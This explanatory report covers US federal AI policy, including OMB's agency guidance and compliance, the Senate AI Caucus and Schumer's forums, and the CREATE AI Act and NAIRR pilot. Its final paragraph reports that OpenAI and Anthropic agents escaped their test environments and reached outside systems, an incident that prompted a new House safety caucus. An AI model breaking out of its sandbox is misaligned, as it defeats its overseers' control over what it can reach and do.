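OMB issued its guidance, M-24-10, in March 2024, two and a half years late. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI probably had more to do with it than the Act did. OMB had gone two years past the statutory deadline without much pressure from anyone in particular, then finished the guidance within five months of Biden's order.

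M-24-10 went well beyond what the Act required. Each agency had to name a chief AI officer within 60 days, and the 24 agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include the main departments, had to set up AI governance boards. Agencies had to publish compliance plans by late September 2024. They also had to apply specified safeguards to AI that could affect people's safety or rights. A chief AI officer could waive a safeguard that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, but had to report the waiver to OMB.

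Compliance improved sharply. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that, of those 24 agencies and 11 other large independent ones, 30 had published a plan or a written statement that they did not use AI. All of the original 24 had done so, 19 of them on time. Across all 266 agencies in the study, only 55 had published either document.

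Many of the plans gave little detail. Of the 42 agencies with full plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI, and 25 were writing rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. But only 9 explained how their safeguards for generative AI worked in practice. Of the new chief AI officers, 89% already had another major job, and about two-thirds of agencies had not asked Congress for AI-specific funding for fiscal year 2025.

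Wang and colleagues put the improvement down largely to attention from senior officials. Officials had been slow to act on an instruction from Congress but moved quickly under White House scrutiny. GAO's findings support this explanation. Its auditors selected 13 requirements on AI management and staffing that were due in March 2024 under Biden's order, and found that officials had fully met all of them.

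Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025 and told OMB to revise the guidance. On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, whose title begins with "Accelerating Federal Use of AI". The new memo kept the chief AI officers, the plans and the waivers. Agencies also had to write policies on generative AI and publish an AI strategy by 30 September 2025.

The new guidance replaced Biden's categories of risky AI with a single one, "high-impact AI". This covers AI used for decisions with a "legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety", even if a person makes the final decision. One high-impact system in GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) is the face-matching software the agency uses to check the identity of people who sign in to government services through Login.gov. Before GSA starts using such a system, its staff must submit an impact statement,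 a plan for independent evaluation and results from real-world tests.

The second round of plans started more slowly. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans and 14 strategies soon after the deadline. Nine of the 24 main agencies had published neither. This gap does not prove that compliance had collapsed, because a government shutdown had begun and the Justice and Defense departments said they would publish later. Wang and colleagues had also counted several late plans from the year before.

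The content had changed little. Agencies again complained of poor data, old computer systems and a lack of skilled staff, and the Energy Department described its problems in almost the same words as in 2024. Most agencies explained how they would grant waivers, but none reported having granted one. Four said they had found no need for any. The others did not say, so outsiders could not tell whether they had applied every safeguard or had not reported the exceptions.

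GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the least favorable account. By July 2025, OMB, OPM and the Transportation Department had carried out four of GAO's 35 recommendations from 2023, and the other 16 agencies had not carried out theirs. Thirty large agencies did publish plans, and the two results differ partly because many of GAO's recommendations were about other duties, such as keeping accurate lists of AI uses.

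The Act may have mattered more in 2025 than in 2021, because it still required OMB to keep guidance in place after a new president revoked Biden's order. The new administration could rewrite M-24-10, as it did, but could not lawfully withdraw it without a replacement.

### The end of the Center's mandate

The Act's section on the Center was due to expire on 27 December 2025, and Congress does not appear to have extended it. An undated copy of the U.S. Code's *AI Center of Excellence* section still has the original five-year limit, but this is weak evidence because the copy could miss a late amendment. Three months before the deadline, GAO still listed running the Center among GSA's current duties.

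GSA could keep the Center open after the expiry, because it had created the Center without a law. The expiry ended only the obligation to advise other agencies, bring experts together and publish information about government AI projects.

By then GSA was doing much of this work under other names. In August 2025 it had launched USAi, a shared platform where agencies can test commercial AI models, and it ran a network for federal staff called the AI Community of Practice. It had also signed deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others that gave agencies a year of access to their models for a dollar or less.

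GSA's web page *SI governance* (2026), updated in October 2026, still has a menu link to "Centers of Excellence", but the plural refers to a wider GSA programme, so the link does not show that the AI center still exists. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use instead of "AI", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

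The five-year limit applied only to the Center. OMB must keep updating its guidance every two years, and GAO gives 3 April 2027 as the date of the next update and April 2037 as the end of the cycle. After each update, agencies have 180 days to publish a new plan or state in writing that they do not use AI.

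## What the caucus and its leaders did after 2020

In 2021, Heinrich and Portman turned to subjects their 2019 bill had barely addressed, including research on AI safety and outside review of the systems that security agencies use. Portman left the Senate in January 2023, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, replaced him as co-chair. Rounds and Heinrich then did their most visible work on AI in a separate group led by Schumer. They also backed a bill to give researchers shared computing power, but Congress has not passed it.

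### The letter and the two bills of 2021

NSF began funding National AI Research Institutes in 2020, each with its own theme. In a letter to NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan, Heinrich and Portman asked for two new themes, one on safety and one on ethics (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, *Heinrich, Portman Urge National Science Foundation To Prioritize Safety And Ethics*). By safety they meant technical work to make AI systems less dangerous, and by ethics they meant "quantitative analysis" of problems such as unfairness and discrimination. They accepted that NSF already considered both across its existing themes, but wanted researchers to pursue them "for their own ends" and not merely as good practice in other fields.

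The letter had no legal force, and NSF met the request only in part. In 2023 it funded an institute on trustworthy AI, led by the University of Maryland. A later funding round paid for institutes on mental health, materials, drug development, science education and human-AI collaboration, according to the agency's *NSF announces $100 million investment in National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes awards*.

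The founders repeated the request in the Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Transparency (AICT) Act, again in a form that would not have bound NSF. Most of the bill carried out recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress had created in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. Its main provisions, as described in the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*, would have:

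- created a chief digital recruiting officer in the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, to find technical staff in companies and universities
- set up a $50 million pilot fund for military AI prototypes
- required a Defense Department plan for the resources it needed to build, test and keep updating AI applications
- told NIST to accredit organisations that could review AI used by those agencies and the FBI, and identify its effects on Americans' privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

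The accreditation scheme went further than the AI Initiative Act, which had no procedure for examining individual systems. But the sponsors' summary doesn't mention any requirement that agencies hire an accredited reviewer or act on the findings. The second bill, the Artificial Intelligence for the Military (AIM) Act, was narrower and would have improved training in AI and other new technologies for junior officers and the Defense Department's leaders.

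Neither bill passed on its own. Congress often moves parts of such bills into the NDAA, so some of their contents may have become law that way. However, *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, which Heinrich's office released in 2026, lists his successes on AI and includes neither bill. According to the same list, Heinrich secured a requirement in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020 for a digital engineering recruitment officer at the Pentagon, but the department acted so slowly that Congress had to press it to comply five years later.

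### Rounds, Schumer and the nine forums

Rounds had become co-chair by July 2023, when Senator Cory Booker's office used the title in a press release. He had a background in national security. Bloomberg Government reported that he had also seen what AI could do in medicine through his late wife's cancer treatment.

By then, Rounds and Heinrich had joined Schumer and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, in the Bipartisan AI Working Group. The group was not part of the caucus, though the caucus's membership list includes everyone in the group except Schumer. The four met every couple of weeks from June 2023, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *READ OUT*, and organised nine "AI Insight Forums" for all senators.

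Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow for the technology. MeriTalk reported that he planned the forums to run alongside committee work so that Congress could produce policy in months instead of years. The first took place behind closed doors in September 2023 with 22 experts. The guest list included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman, along with people from civil rights groups, labour and the arts. Later sessions dealt with copyright and with how well people can understand an AI system's decisions.

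The last two forums, on 6 December, covered national security and what Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) called "doomsday scenarios". Rounds told reporters afterwards that the group was considering "five or six" bills, but he would not name them. Heinrich had already said in The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely* that a law was unlikely in 2023, though he could imagine a package the following year.

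The caucus set out in 2019 to connect senators with experts. Schumer's group did this on a much larger scale, probably because a majority leader can gather chief executives and senators more easily than two caucus chairs can.

### The roadmap of May 2024

The four senators published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Dowdall's *U.S. Senate releases roadmap on artificial intelligence* summarised them for county governments. The senators' largest proposal was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year, a figure from the National Security Commission on AI. The AI Initiative Act would have authorised $440 million a year, though for a narrower set of programmes.

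The senators were less definite about regulation. They supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and asked committees to consider bills on faked election material, sexual images made without consent, and transparency. They wanted agencies to enforce existing law against AI companies and users. They did not draft bills or propose a new regulator.

Civil society groups, including the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, responded with a "shadow report" arguing that the senators had given industry too much influence over the forums and offered it public investment while postponing enforceable rules. Young defended the roadmap in Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap* as "the most comprehensive and impactful bipartisan recommendations" on AI that the legislative branch had issued. Schumer addressed the lack of rules by saying that committees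 should bring forward bills as they became ready instead of waiting for one law on everything.

His approach was reasonable for a subject that so many committees handle, but it depended on those committees acting. Congress ended its term in January 2025 without passing the package Heinrich had hoped for. By then Schumer's party had lost its majority, and he no longer controlled the Senate's schedule.

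### Shared computing for researchers

Among other things, the roadmap called for Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act and fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The idea behind the NAIRR is that academics cannot study the most advanced AI if only large companies can afford the computers, data and software. Researchers would apply to one national service for access to all three.

The NDAA for fiscal year 2021 created a task force to plan the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. The task force published its final report in January 2023, estimating the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Legislation to carry out the plan followed on 28 July (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Heinrich, Booker, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Expand Access*, 2023). Heinrich was the lead sponsor.

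Biden ordered a pilot of the NAIRR in autumn 2023, and NSF launched it in January 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the CREATE AI Act later that year. The House Science Committee followed in September (Axios, 2024), but neither chamber held a final vote. Heinrich also put $30 million for the NAIRR into a Senate spending bill for fiscal year 2025. Congress never passed that bill and instead largely extended the previous year's spending.

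Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the House bill in March 2025. Young reintroduced the Senate version on 29 April 2026, with Heinrich, Rounds and Booker as cosponsors. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would give NSF a year to establish the NAIRR and would put an office inside the agency to manage it. Most users would come from universities, nonprofits and government bodies. Small businesses with federal funding could also apply, but people working for certain foreign governments could not. The office could charge fees but would have to offer some free access.

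The Senate bill does not authorize a specific sum. The House sponsors would rely on contributions from agencies and industry instead of new federal appropriations, according to MeriTalk. Both bills differ greatly from the task force's plan for a publicly funded service, and the change may have made it easier to win Republican support.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved its version by 29 to 0. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action by early September. The Senate bill was still in the Commerce Committee in June, with Schumer and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, among its sponsors, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass one first. A draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also write the NAIRR into law, alongside safety provisions for the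 most advanced models. It would override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call (2026), which makes it much more contentious than the CREATE AI Act.

NSF has gone ahead without a new law. An NSF spokesman told FedScoop that the pilot survived Trump's decision to revoke Biden's order (*Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*). In its first two and a half years, the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre.

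That money pays for coordination, a website, training and user support. The computing power has to come from other programmes and partners, including more than 25 private organisations that took part in the pilot. A statute would therefore require NSF to keep the NAIRR going, since it already exists.

### A caucus director turned lobbyist

ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists the first version of the CREATE AI Act with three other AI bills. It names two lobbyists, including Tony Samp, and lists his earlier job as senior policy adviser to Heinrich, the bill's sponsor. The record does not show what position OpenAI took on the bill or whom Samp contacted.

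Samp, who now works at the law firm DLA Piper, was the caucus's founding director and the principal author of the AI Initiative Act for Heinrich, according to the firm's biography page, *Tony Samp*. He also advised the National Security Commission on AI. The firm began lobbying Congress for OpenAI in October 2023, as Bloomberg Law reported, while the Senate forums were under way.

### The claim of 15 laws

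The Senate AI Caucus page lists five of the 15 bills that the caucus counts as its own. All five passed as parts of the 2020 spending package or the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, so the caucus's total is not a count of separate Acts.

| Measure | What it did | Connection to the caucus |
|---|---|---|
| AI Initiative Act | Coordinated federal AI research | Heinrich and Portman's bill, but Congress mostly used a House text |
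| NAIRR Task Force Act | Created the group that planned the NAIRR | Portman helped write it |
| AI in Government Act | Required guidance on agencies' use of AI | Four founding members sponsored the 2019 bill; three had first introduced it before the caucus existed |
| Deepfake Report Act | Required yearly Homeland Security reports on the threat from faked media | Portman introduced it in 2019 |
| AI for the Armed Forces Act | Turned the national security commission's advice on military AI training into law | Heinrich and Portman's bill |

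The caucus does not name the other ten on the page. Portman counted eight for 2020 alone. If he and the caucus counted the same way, the remaining seven became law in 2019 or after 2020.

The total depends on what the caucus's leaders count. Counting every bill a member sponsored would be a very loose standard, because a group of more than a dozen senators on many committees could claim much of the AI legislation that passes through the Senate.

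A stricter test would count only measures that the caucus's leaders introduced after the launch and whose substance Congress kept. The Deepfake Report Act and the AI for the Armed Forces Act have the best claims to pass it. Even so, these bills were the work of two senators and their staff, who might have written them without a caucus. To show that the caucus itself made a difference, its leaders would need to point to votes it won or disputes it settled, and the page gives no such examples.

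The Deepfake Report Act was also a modest achievement. It required officials to study faked media but did not restrict anyone from making it.

### The caucus in 2025 and 2026

The caucus's page listed 17 members in July 2026, ten Democrats and seven Republicans. Two of the Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Mitt Romney of Utah, had left the Senate in January 2025. The list also included Husted, who joined the Senate that month, so somebody had updated the page without removing Braun and Romney. Four of the six founding members remained: Heinrich, Schatz, Peters and Ernst.

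The caucus's leaders do not appear to have publicised any briefing, event or joint statement in its name in 2025 or 2026. It may have met privately, since staff briefings seldom leave a public record. In September 2026, Heinrich's web page about AI still listed Schumer as majority leader, a post he had lost 20 months earlier, and its newest item was from May 2025. In that item, Heinrich and Rounds asked for public comments on the American Science Acceleration Project, their plan to make scientific progress ten times faster by 2030.

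The members did more individually than the caucus did as a group. Heinrich introduced bills on AI in medical devices and pandemic preparedness, and another to let financial firms test AI under regulators' supervision. Rounds and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wrote to the White House to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* lists Rounds as chairman of the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity.

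In the House, 26 members founded a separate AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November 2026. They acted after OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped their test environments and reached outside systems, according to *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026). The founders plan to draft and endorse safety bills and to call in developers, independent experts and officials soon after a serious incident. George Whitesides, a California Democrat and one of the three co-chairs, said most existing House groups focused on educating members or on writing bills within their own parties.
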